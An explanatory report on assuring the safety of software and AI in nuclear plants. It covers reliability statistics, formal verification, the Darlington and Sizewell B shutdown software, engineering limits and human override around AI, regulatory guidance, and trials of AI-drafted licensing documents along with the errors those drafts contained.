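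*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what an expert's stated confidence can safely support. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands and can say nothing more, there might be a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails. The overall chance of failure on any one demand could then be slightly over 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt.

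It may be reasonable to believe strongly that a short program is perfect if several teams have checked it line by line. That belief is much harder to defend for a learned system. The developers of the NRC's pump classifier, for example, already knew that it made occasional errors.

A proof could justify strong belief in a narrower claim, such as a limit on a network's output. Many networks consist of units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. If a unit computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, then 2*a* − *b* lies between −1 and 2, so the output cannot exceed 2 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. A verification program applies this reasoning to a whole network, splitting the problem into cases by which units output zero. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, so the program has to rule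 out most of them in bulk.

The best-known early results come from aviation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Their software proved some of the properties they specified, found counterexamples to others and timed out on a few.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof may contain an error and that it concerns a formal description, which may not match the real product and its surroundings. The second objection is more serious for learned systems. Someone has to write down the property to be proved, and developers often turn to learning because they can't write down the full rule. They could still prove something useful, for example that a diagnosis never changes when a reading moves by less than the sensor's normal error. But no proof about the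 NRC's pump monitor would have exposed the heat exchanger leak, which barely changed the monitor's inputs.

Evidence from operating experience doesn't depend on whether tests are realistic. Records from a great many American telephone switches in service reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The outage, which Littlewood and Strigini mention briefly, shows that a system with a long good record can still fail badly.

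A plant could collect similar experience by running a learned system alongside its existing protection, with no power to act. Real demands on the protection system are too rare for this to support a strong claim about reliability. If each of the 94 American reactors had one trip a year, collecting 46,000 trips would take about 490 years. Running in parallel is much better for measuring false alarms, because every hour without a real demand adds evidence about how often they occur.

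### Darlington: proof after the fact

Regulators have previously faced software they couldn't fully trust. In the 1980s, Ontario Hydro built a four-reactor plant at Darlington, near Toronto, that used computers to determine when to shut down the reactors. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes these shutdown systems as the first software-based safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant.

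Each reactor had two shutdown systems, one that dropped rods into the core and one that injected a neutron-absorbing liquid. The two systems used different makes of computer and different programming languages. Each had three channels, two of which had to agree. Each system had to be available more than 99.9% of the time.

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle in 1982, but by 1987 it doubted that anyone could review the finished code. It hired David Parnas, a software researcher, who recommended a rewrite. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that new code would bring new risks. In 1989 the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection instead, according to *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993).

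One group rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for each condition. A second group used the code to produce tables of what each routine did. A third compared the two sets and investigated every difference. The company then walked the regulator through the results. The code was about 26,000 lines long, and the paperwork for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders.

The inspection took about 35 person-years. The shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of it for verification, although Ontario Hydro had expected software to save it 1 million. The delay cost much more, at 20 million dollars a month in interest for at least two or three months and perhaps up to a year.

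People involved disagreed about what this spending achieved. Parnas said the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and the system's developer thought the software was already good enough and saw the formal work as something they had to do to get a licence. A separate analysis led by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, found no error that could create a hazard but prompted 42 changes.

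Ontario Hydro also introduced random testing, but Parnas doubted its value because staff were checking the results by hand and had fallen several months behind. When he asked to see one result, he found a discrepancy. A large number of tests is worth little until the results have been reliably checked.

The board licensed full-power operation in February 1990 but called the software unsuitable in the longer term and ordered a redesign. Wassyng and colleagues report that the first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because any change might have required repeating the whole verification.

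The engineers designed the new software to be easier to verify. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, describe tables in which exactly one condition had to be true in every situation, so the software always had exactly one correct response. The new code for the first system had about 40,000 lines, including comments, with 84 inputs and 27 outputs. The regulator then audited part of the work, and the developers couldn't predict which part.

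### Sizewell B: a second system without a computer

Britain's nuclear regulator faced the same problem at Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Virus Bulletin (1993), a computer security magazine, reported that the primary protection system's software had more than 100,000 lines. According to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister said the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. He added that the secondary protection system was not computer-based.

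With this second system, the software no longer had to meet the overall target of 10⁻⁷ alone. If the computers failed once in 10,000 demands and the secondary system once in 1,000, the two together would meet the target, provided that they shared no causes of failure. A programming error couldn't affect the secondary system, which ran no program, but a faulty sensor or a mistaken analysis of an accident could still affect both.

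Nuclear Electric's evidence came from several kinds of checking. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers how analysts examined the finished code without running it. They used MALPAS, which converts a program into a mathematical form that analysts can compare with its specification. The company's engineers also worked to show that the program stored in the memory chips matched the code the analysts had read.

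Testers then ran the equipment itself. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme, planned for the second half of 1992, that fed simulated signals to a representative set of the hardware. The programme would have needed the 46,000 clean runs in the table above to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 by statistics alone.

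The British Computer Society wrote an open letter suggesting ways to reassure its members about the software. The inspectorate replied that it was already dealing with any safety issues the suggestions raised (Hansard, 1993). The owner had planned to load fuel in December 1993 (Hansard, 1990), and the plant first supplied electricity in February 1995. It is unclear how much of the delay the software caused.

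British practice is still similar to this. Hinkley Point C's protection software is also due to be analysed with MALPAS. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, in Modern Power Systems, calls this the tool's biggest formal proof so far. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British plants, inspected functional tests of the system in Germany in March 2024 and described testing as a significant part of the safety justification (ONR, 2024).

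The main checks at both plants relied on a specification. At Darlington, an analyst could compare a row of the requirements with a row derived from the code to see whether they agreed. A trained network has no such rows, so a regulator who wanted the same assurance would have to settle for proofs of selected properties.

### Learned systems by 2026

Published evidence for learned systems in nuclear plants falls far short of the standard that regulators applied to these shutdown computers. The NRC's pump monitor identified the malfunction in all 27 of its combined tests. With *n* = 27, the formula shows only that the failure probability is below about 16 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence.

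More simulation could improve that figure quickly. Each test was one simulated hour, so 100 simulators running in real time could complete 46,050 tests in 19 days. But all of those tests might again use only the six malfunctions the monitor could recognise. If faults like the heat exchanger leak made up 1 per cent of real demands, the monitor would fail at least 1 demand in 100, however many of the other tests it passed. The figure's accuracy therefore depends on the list of faults tested, and nobody can get a complete list from the software's own test results.

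Formal verification has not filled the gap. In *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025) had professional software engineers apply commercial tools to a published control problem. They observe that formal methods have usually required rare and expensive skills. The paper addresses the development of nuclear control systems in general. No one appears to have published a proof for a learned system that protects a working reactor, so the 300-unit aviation networks remain the closest well-documented comparison.

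The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators stated jointly in 2024 that no method yet exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The formula still works for a frozen model with a narrow task, a trustworthy judge and a realistic set of demands. Engineers could use it in such cases to support a claim of perhaps one failure in 100 or 1,000 demands. If the model changes after testing or meets conditions nobody simulated, the formula would give a precise number with little evidence to support it.

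## Engineering limits placed around AI

Nobody can yet measure how often a machine-learning system will fail in a demanding safety role, so engineers try to use the equipment around it to limit the harm from its errors. A household fuse works the same way, cutting the current when too much flows, whatever fault in the appliance caused it.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, sets out three ways a plant could justify using AI. It could argue that every possible output is harmless, that other parts of the system stop the harmful ones, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. All three arguments concern the whole system, because Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component itself.

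### Limits on inputs and outputs

Suppose a learned system sets the position of a cooling water valve. Ordinary software between the system and the valve can block any command outside 40 to 60 per cent open, or a mechanical stop can keep the valve within that range. If engineers show that every position in the range is safe, they don't need to know why the system chose 52 per cent.

Setting limits gets harder with each extra output. Two pumps may each be safe at full speed while the pipe they share can't carry both flows. A valve that swings between 40 and 60 per cent every few seconds stays within its position limits, but it wears out and disturbs the equipment downstream. Adelard warns that learned systems can be more sensitive to noise in their inputs and may oscillate as a result. A second limit, on how fast the valve may move, would help.

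An AI's outputs may be useless even when limits keep them safe. As Adelard points out, a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe, so the plant also has to show that the AI does better than conventional equipment. Narrowing the range of permitted outputs makes the safety argument easier but usually reduces the benefit.

Input limits keep the AI within the conditions for which its developers built and tested it. A simple program could switch the AI off whenever reactor power falls below 90 per cent. But readings that are each normal can form a combination that the developers never saw, and some conditions are hard to express as a number. Adelard's example is an image system that works only in certain lighting. Judging whether a picture is well enough lit is much harder than checking a temperature, so installing more lamps may be easier than monitoring the light.

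Detectors of unfamiliar data measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. They usually learn from the same data as the main model, so they share its gaps. The anomaly detector in the NRC's pump study, for instance, missed the heat exchanger leak. Adelard concludes that plants shouldn't rely heavily on such detectors for now. It also warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

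### Checking the answer by other means

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A machine-learning system might propose arrangements of fuel for a reactor core, and a physics program could then reject any that would overheat. Adelard argues that even a very high failure rate may be acceptable in such design work, because engineers need only one good design and can discard the rest.

That argument works only if the checker almost never accepts an unsafe design. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 designs, of which 10 are safe, and the checker accepts all the safe ones but also 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. It will accept the 10 safe designs and about 10 unsafe ones, so about half of the designs that pass will be unsafe. To reduce the expected number of unsafe designs that pass to 0.1, the checker would have to accept only about one in 10,000 unsafe designs.

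A check can also be applied in the wrong place. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal for sorting nuclear waste in which AI picks out certain items from camera images and a separate, non-AI gamma detector verifies their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items. The gamma detector can catch items that the AI picked out wrongly, but if it measures only the AI's selections, it can't catch items that the AI overlooked. Overlooked items waste expensive storage space if they stay with the more radioactive waste, but if they go with the less radioactive waste, some may end up in a store that is not suitable for them. The present manual process has had no such errors.

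The same project examined the use of AI to inspect X-ray images of welds. One AI component would detect defects and another would select those that needed action. A radiographer would review the selected defects and only a sample of the rest. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 per cent of serious defects, with 95 per cent confidence. Under the test formula for shutdown systems, detecting 29 out of 29 defects would be enough to show that the target had been met.

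Suppose a batch of images contains 10 serious defects and the AI misses one. If the radiographer reviews a random tenth of the images the AI cleared, the sample has only a 10 per cent chance of including the missed defect. Such sampling is a good way to estimate the AI's error rate over time, but it does little to protect the weld with the missed defect.

### Isolation, fallback and human override

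Isolation means giving the AI no path to disturb more important equipment. A plant can send sensor data to a diagnostic program through a one-way link, so that the program cannot send anything to the protection system. But people still act on the program's output, as staff at Limerick did when they disconnected core sensors. Adelard therefore wants a very careful demonstration of independence, and doubts that anyone could provide one for a highly autonomous system, because it would require a list of everything the system might do.

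If a monitor detects trouble, something else has to take over. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, because a plant with a conventional system that could do the same job would probably use it in the first place. A cruder fallback is sometimes enough, such as a simple controller that holds a valve in a fixed position. Shutting down is another option, but then every false alarm shuts down the plant.

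The fallback must start before the plant reaches its limit:

switching point = limit − (fastest possible rise × time the fallback needs)

If the coolant must stay below 320 °C and the AI's worst command could heat it by 2 °C per second, the monitor has to switch at 300 °C to a fallback that needs 10 seconds to work. A plant that normally runs at 305 °C could never use the AI. Slowing the valve would reduce the fastest possible rise and let the monitor switch at a higher temperature. If engineers have underestimated the rise or the delay, the fallback will start too late.

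Adelard distinguishes three arrangements for human control of AI. In the strictest, the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. In the next, a person mediates all decisions, or at least the key ones, which Adelard considers the most realistic option for nuclear plants. In the loosest, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. All three depend on someone noticing the AI's errors. The override also needs its own connection to the equipment, because a stop button that works through the AI's computer can fail when that computer does.

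### The three-regulator paper of September 2024

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), UK ONR and US NRC, is the most widely shared official view of these measures. The paper does not set requirements or give formal guidance, and if one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the others don't have to.

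The regulators start from existing engineering principles, including independent layers of defence. They acknowledge that the current standards were not written with AI in mind and that nuclear standards for AI are unlikely soon. A plant that wants an AI adviser in its control room should therefore collect the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify what they don't cover, and fill the gaps. It could fill them with AI techniques that show how the adviser might fail, or with conventional equipment that the standards fully cover.

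The paper sorts uses of AI into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. The table's lower row contains the regulators' own examples, and the upper row contains illustrations.

| | AI informs or assists a person | AI makes decisions, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: searching old training records | Region 2: adjusting the heating in an office block |
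| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: helping to design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection |

Regions three and four differ in whether there is time to check the AI's output before it takes effect. If AI proposes a new support for an emergency cooling pipe, engineers can spend weeks recalculating the loads before anyone builds it. If AI adjusts the control rods every second, a person might be able to verify each command in principle, but not before the rods move. A plant with a region three tool therefore needs a robust process for verifying the tool's output. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to compensate when it fails.

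The time available depends on staffing as well as technology. If a tool proposes 200 maintenance changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours of engineers' time. Two engineers working eight hours each could check fewer than a third of them. If the plant approved the rest unchecked, the tool would in practice move towards region four without any change to its software.

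CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend using the simplest possible technology because analysts can identify most of the ways it could fail. For example, an analyst can list most of the possible faults in a pressure trip, such as a stuck sensor or a wrong setting, but a network with dozens of inputs has far too many combinations to list. The regulators suggest putting the simplest possible equipment alongside AI to stop its unknown failures from causing harm. They also warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

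AI may be justified in some hazardous work. For example, workers handle radioactive material through gloves built into a sealed cabinet called a glove box. Using AI there could reduce their radiation dose, and the risk of it damaging the cabinet may be negligible by comparison. In other cases, the consequences of failure may be so severe that a plant would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

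The paper also covers changes of use. If a plant moves a camera system that watches for fires from an auxiliary building to a room full of safety-related equipment, it needs to evaluate the system again, because the system's training may not have covered the conditions there. An error that was tolerable in the auxiliary building may also matter much more in the new room.

ONR has since become a little more optimistic. In April 2026 it said it was seeing signs that suitable design around the AI might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

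### How a maintenance tool can increase risk

In the regulators' best example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for the turbine, which is mostly outside the safety-related class, and identifies jobs that the plant could do less often. With less maintenance, the turbine has more unnecessary trips. Some of those trips also shut down the reactor, and each shutdown is another demand on the protection system.

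The paper gives no figures, but the effect is easy to calculate. If the plant has *f* shutdown demands a year and protection fails on each with probability *p*, the expected number of unprotected demands is

*f* × *p* per year

The following numbers are illustrative. Protection fails once in 10,000 demands throughout.

| | Shutdown demands a year | Unprotected demands a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
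| Before the cuts in maintenance | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| After the cuts | 2 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |

The risk has quadrupled even though the AI never acted on the protection system, and an operator who looked only at the tool's non-safety classification would have missed the increase. An unprotected demand does not necessarily cause an accident, because other layers of defence remain. But restoring the original risk would require a protection system that fails only once in 40,000 demands. Demonstrating that at 99 per cent confidence would take about 184,000 tests without a failure, compared with 46,000 before.

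Staff might not notice the change quickly. If trips occur independently at an average of two a year, there is a 41 per cent chance of no more than one in the first year. That would look normal to staff used to one every two years. Many plants might use the same tool. If all 94 American reactors followed its advice with the same result, the average interval between unprotected demands across the fleet would fall from about 213 years to 53.

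An AI tool that correctly identified unnecessary maintenance might reduce the number of trips, because maintenance can itself introduce faults. The plant has to compare the expected trip rate with and without the tool before it cuts any maintenance, then make the cuts gradually enough to reverse them.

### The RegLab exercise

Regulators, plant owners and technology developers have since worked through a similar problem in more detail in RegLab, a project run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Participants discuss how they would handle a hypothetical but realistic use of new technology. The project's supporters include nuclear regulators or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, stress that taking part is not a shortcut through licensing or an endorsement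 of the technology.

The first cycle ran from August to October 2025 and concerned AI for detecting anomalies in a plant's live operating data. According to ANS, participants defined the problem, developed a use for the AI and wrote a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards (controls against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons) and environmental protection. They then examined the case over two workshops.

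The group thought such a system could detect faults earlier, improve safety margins and reduce costs. It was more cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. A plant that normally runs 20 °C below a limit can absorb a 10 °C error, but one that runs 5 °C below it can't. Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. They also wanted independent verification of the data, records that would let an auditor trace the data, and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

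The main conclusion in NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* is that explainability alone is insufficient for applications with high safety implications. This holds even if explanation methods improve. An accurate explanation of a wrong command helps only if somebody reads it, recognises the mistake and has time to act, whereas an output limit works without human intervention.

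The NEA reports that AI systems must be able to "show their working" in a form that people can measure and audit. Current explanation methods are too unreliable for this, so for serious uses plants may have to choose a simpler model or rely on evidence from outside the model.

The participants had no real system to test, so their findings are expert judgement and don't show how well any of the barriers would work. They recommended that working groups write guidance on testing, the practical boundaries of AI use and managing the remaining risk through defence in depth.

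A second cycle was closer to the turbine example. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 40 people from eight countries in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2026. Participants considered AI agents that would plan maintenance and improve equipment reliability, both under human supervision and with full autonomy. NEA promised a public report on the findings.

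### Does independent protection make it unnecessary to understand the AI?

A high-pressure trip works the same way whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or a bad command from a machine-learning system raised the pressure. Nobody fully understands an operator's brain either, and plants manage the risk of human error with training, procedures and automatic protection. It is therefore reasonable to ask why regulators should want to understand software better than they understand people.

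The argument holds for much of what happens inside a model. If engineers have shown that every possible output is safe, explaining the network's individual neurons would add almost nothing to the safety case. But the maintenance example shows that a plant also needs to know how often the AI will cause demands on its protection systems, because even excellent protection sometimes fails.

Protection may also be less independent than it looks. If the maintenance tool advises on testing the protection system as well as the turbine, bad advice could raise the chance that protection fails when needed from one in 10,000 demands to one in 1,000. With two demands a year, protection would then be expected to fail 0.002 times a year, 40 times the original figure. Sharing a faulty sensor could have a similar effect, as with other common-cause failures.

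Designers choose trip limits by analysing a list of accidents that start from known plant conditions. A learned controller might keep the plant in a condition that the analysis didn't cover, where a trip at the normal limit would come too late. Other AI errors, such as approving a defective weld or sending waste to the wrong store, don't trigger any protection system.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that equipment which limits an AI's outputs may eliminate the consequences of its unexpected failures, but they say a plant must still understand certain things about the AI before relying on that equipment. The most useful of these are which equipment and decisions the AI can influence, which sensors it shares with the protection system, and how often its errors lead to a demand on that system. Engineers can learn most of this from wiring diagrams, work procedures and trip records, without explaining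 the model's internal calculations.

This approach doesn't work if nobody can list what the AI might do. Adelard therefore expects plants to use fully autonomous AI only where it has no safety significance or where something outside the AI restricts it, such as when a robot works in an enclosed space.

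## AI in writing and reviewing safety documents

A plant's protective equipment relies on limits calculated years earlier in the safety analysis, a study of what would happen in an accident. These limits include the pressure that triggers a trip, the flow an emergency pump must deliver and the leakage allowed from a containment. If one of them is wrong, the alarm tied to it can fail to sound when it should, even if the alarm works as designed.

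Suppose a plant needs an emergency pump that delivers 100 litres a second, but an error in the analysis puts the figure at 80. The owner buys an 80-litre pump, and every routine test for the next 30 years confirms that it delivers 80. The shortfall matters only in an accident that requires the full 100. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, use the term "slow disasters" for accidents that result from old decisions like this. At Fukushima Daiichi, designers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both choices made the 2011 accident worse.

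### From source documents to a licence

Developers have begun to use language models to write safety analyses. The work has six steps, and an error can enter or go unnoticed at any of them.

| Step | How an error can enter or survive | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: software selects passages from design documents | It selects an old revision, or can't read a table stored as an image | The engineer responsible for the design document |
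| Drafting: a language model writes the section | The model changes a number, adds equipment the plant lacks or leaves some out | A safety analyst who knows the plant |
| Calculation: an engineer or software sets up a simulation | A wrong unit or starting condition produces a plausible result | An analyst who repeats the calculation from the original data |
| Human check | The reviewer reads for sense and doesn't open the sources | A second reviewer who does |
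| Submission | The design has changed since the software wrote the draft | The engineer who made the change |
| Regulatory review | Staff check only a sample, or their software makes the applicant's mistake again | The regulator's specialists, with their own calculations |

Errors get harder to find as the work proceeds, because later documents copy earlier ones. A wrong number that appears in a draft, a simulation and a test procedure looks as if three sources confirm it.

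### What the drafting trials found

Idaho National Laboratory announced a collaboration with Microsoft on licensing documents in July 2025. The laboratory's report on the results, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026), describes using a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled microreactor in a real test facility. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the laboratory's government cloud did not yet offer a newer generation.

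Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter. It gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20 megawatts. It described emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which this reactor doesn't have. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents.

A specialist would spot those mistakes quickly, but a wrong number in a section on the plant's main structures was much harder to see. The design document limits leakage from the containment to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at the test pressure, but the draft gave the limit as 10,500. If the test procedure had used that figure, a containment leaking 8,000 would have passed. Because 10,500 looks plausible, a reviewer would have to check the design document to find the error.

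The researchers also gave this section to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both got the leakage limit right. On a five-point scale for accuracy, technical detail, completeness and citations, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude scored 5 on every criterion. These scores are judgements of a single section and do not measure how often each tool makes errors. GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness even though its draft did not mention the reactor protection system. A reviewer who confirmed every sentence of that draft could still miss this omission, which was its most serious fault.

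Retrieval settings also changed the draft's content. The tool scores each passage for relevance and discards those below a threshold, normally 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent added features such as a secondary control centre, which many plants have but the researchers could not clearly trace to the source documents. Raising it to 100 per cent removed the wind and snow loads that the buildings must withstand.

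The analysts estimated that starting from the AI's chapter would halve the work of writing the document, but nobody timed the work. Sinha Roy and colleagues mention in the tool's favour that the people who ran it were not nuclear safety specialists.

In a Department of Energy trial, Gordian, a tool from the AI company Everstar, used the preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor to write a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team normally takes four to six weeks, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department authorizes test reactors on its own sites, while commercial reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the two processes require different paperwork.

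An expert checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert found that it matched what one would expect of a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first complete draft. The Department of Energy gave no error rate and was still developing a scoring scheme when it announced the result.

Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in its sources, problems that human reviewers can miss even after several rounds. But it had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a pressure normally stays between 60 and 70 bar and must never exceed 85. A draft that gives the normal range as 60 to 85 bar would let operators run right up to the safety limit, with no margin left. Both numbers are in the source documents, so checking that each number has a source would not reveal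 the mistake.

### Screening plant changes

Nuclear plants often change equipment and procedures, and an NRC rule lets them make many of these changes without prior approval. Staff have to work out which changes need approval. In slides for an NRC workshop in September 2025, the company Nuclearn said that for every 100 changes staff check to see which rule applies, about 10 need a screening and 1 needs a full evaluation. It rated the first check as easy for people and moderately hard for AI, the screening as easier for AI, and the evaluation as difficult for both.

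An error could do most harm in the early steps, because a change that the software dismisses there gets no further examination. If the software wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the important changes at each of the first two steps, about 10 per cent would go ahead without an evaluation (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). The 5 per cent is illustrative, as nobody appears to have published a measured rate. An engineer could measure the rate by rechecking a random sample of the dismissed changes, as with the weld images.

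### AI at the regulator

The NRC also uses AI in its own work. In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed two tools in use: SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight, and Microsoft Copilot, for office tasks. NRC slides from September 2025 describe a "Technical Reviewer Companion" for applications to raise a reactor's power. The tool compares an application with precedents, checks it against reviewers' past questions and extracts the relevant parts of the licensing basis. Staff were testing its prompts on live applications.

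Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* adds licence renewals and repeat reactor designs to the list of uses. The NRC also planned to use AI in 2026 for acceptance reviews, which decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. An NRC official told FedScoop in 2026 that most of the agency's uses were still pilots. The plan promises performance measures but contains no error rate or accuracy target.

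Precedents are most useful for repeat designs, where reviewers should question departures from the last application, and less useful for new types of reactor. A mistake that reviewers missed last time also becomes part of the precedent.

### The 18-month limit

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives the NRC at most 18 months to review an application for a new reactor. The slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, May 2026) compare this with about seven years and $500 million for the small reactor designed by the American company NuScale.

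Much of a review consists of questions and answers. NRC staff send the applicant formal requests for additional information, and each round usually takes 60 to 90 days. NuScale's application drew more than 4,000 questions. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent for the applicant and another for the regulator exchange messages directly and record them in a permanent, signed log. The agents could settle routine questions without human approval, but a named person would have to sign anything binding, such as a formal request.

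The researchers, most of them at Argonne National Laboratory, estimate that this would cut a review of NuScale's size from 42 months to 15. If each side used AI only for its own drafting, the review would take 21 months. On those figures, a review that large could meet the president's deadline only if the agents dealt with each other directly. But the savings depend on the researchers' own assumptions that AI can replace 40 to 98 per cent of human labour, depending on the question's difficulty and the scenario.

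Two of the supporting numbers are weaker than they look. Dave's slides compare a projected cost of $28 million with NuScale's $500 million, a saving of 94 per cent. Against the paper's own baseline of $89 million for the question-and-answer work, the saving is about 69 per cent. The researchers also report that 95 per cent of 1,236 licensing documents had no "blocking issue". They use that term for something like waiting for NRC guidance or a supplier's data, so a question with no blocking issue can still require weeks of engineering.

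A deadline could still help by reducing delays that don't improve safety, such as a question waiting two months in a queue. The danger comes near the end of the 18 months, when a reviewer who finds a discrepancy has to choose between pursuing it and finishing on time.

### The AI Now critique

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, objects to using generative AI for this work at all. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that applicants write safety analyses so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, and that producing documents is not the main purpose of licensing. If software writes the analysis, the company can have the document without understanding the risks.

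They also warn that a language model can produce convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, and that reviewers tend to trust software output. They think checking such text properly would probably take longer than writing it without AI, and that artificial deadlines push regulators to skip steps. Attackers might also tamper with a model or its data so that it produces a case for an unsafe plant. The AI Now Institute has since called for a federal ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

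Some of this evidence is out of date. The report cites a test in which GPT-4o and an early Claude model scored below 50 per cent on factual questions, but those models answered from memory, without the design documents that a drafting tool receives. It also cites a finding that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but that study tested tools from early 2025. The Idaho comparison suggests that newer models make fewer errors of this kind.

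Even if AI drafts contained few errors, relying on them could leave engineers with a weaker understanding of the plant. An engineer who spends a month writing a chapter on the cooling system learns where the margins are thin and which assumptions are doubtful, while someone who edits a finished draft may never look into either. The Idaho trial illustrates this concern, because people without a background in nuclear safety produced a chapter that specialists considered a usable start.

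Developers and agencies reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and the NRC states that AI does not replace professional judgement. These assurances make clear who is responsible for an error, but they are not evidence that the responsible person will find it.

### What a reviewer needs

Every claim needs a link to its exact source so that a reviewer can catch errors such as a leakage limit of 10,500, and the reviewer needs time to follow the links. If each of Gordian's 208 pages contains five claims worth checking, and each claim takes five minutes, one person would need about 87 hours, or 11 working days. The advertised single day therefore leaves out most of the work. Checking would still be quicker than a team working for four to six weeks, so AI Now's prediction that checking would take longer than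 writing looks too strong.

A reviewer can't find omissions by checking source links, and needs a separate list of what the document must contain, made without looking at the draft. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) planned a six-month pilot of software that compiles the requirements for an application and assesses how well the document addresses each one. With such a list, a reviewer would notice that a section on the protection system was missing, but would be less likely to notice that an existing section analysed the wrong accident.

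In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial opinion on conclusions that matter to safety before seeing the AI's output. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, so concern about over-reliance on AI extends beyond the industry's critics. He thinks slow review has advantages over decision-making in an emergency, including several layers of checking and written reasons. But he cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Additional reviewers may therefore add little if each assumes that someone else has checked the sources. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is still limited.

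He also proposes planting errors in documents to see how many the reviewers find. The results can give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain:

total real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors and 45 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 45 × 20/18 = 50, so about five are still in the document. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. A planted leakage limit of 10,500 would be a fair test, unlike a spelling mistake. The testers must also list the errors they plant and remove them all afterwards.

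### When both sides use similar models

A regulator's review is valuable partly because different people look at the problem afresh. That independence could shrink if safety documents are written and reviewed with the same AI models and sources. The Idaho tool ran on an OpenAI model, and by January 2026 the NRC was preparing to test OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Gordian searches the NRC's public document database, which also supplies the agency's precedents.

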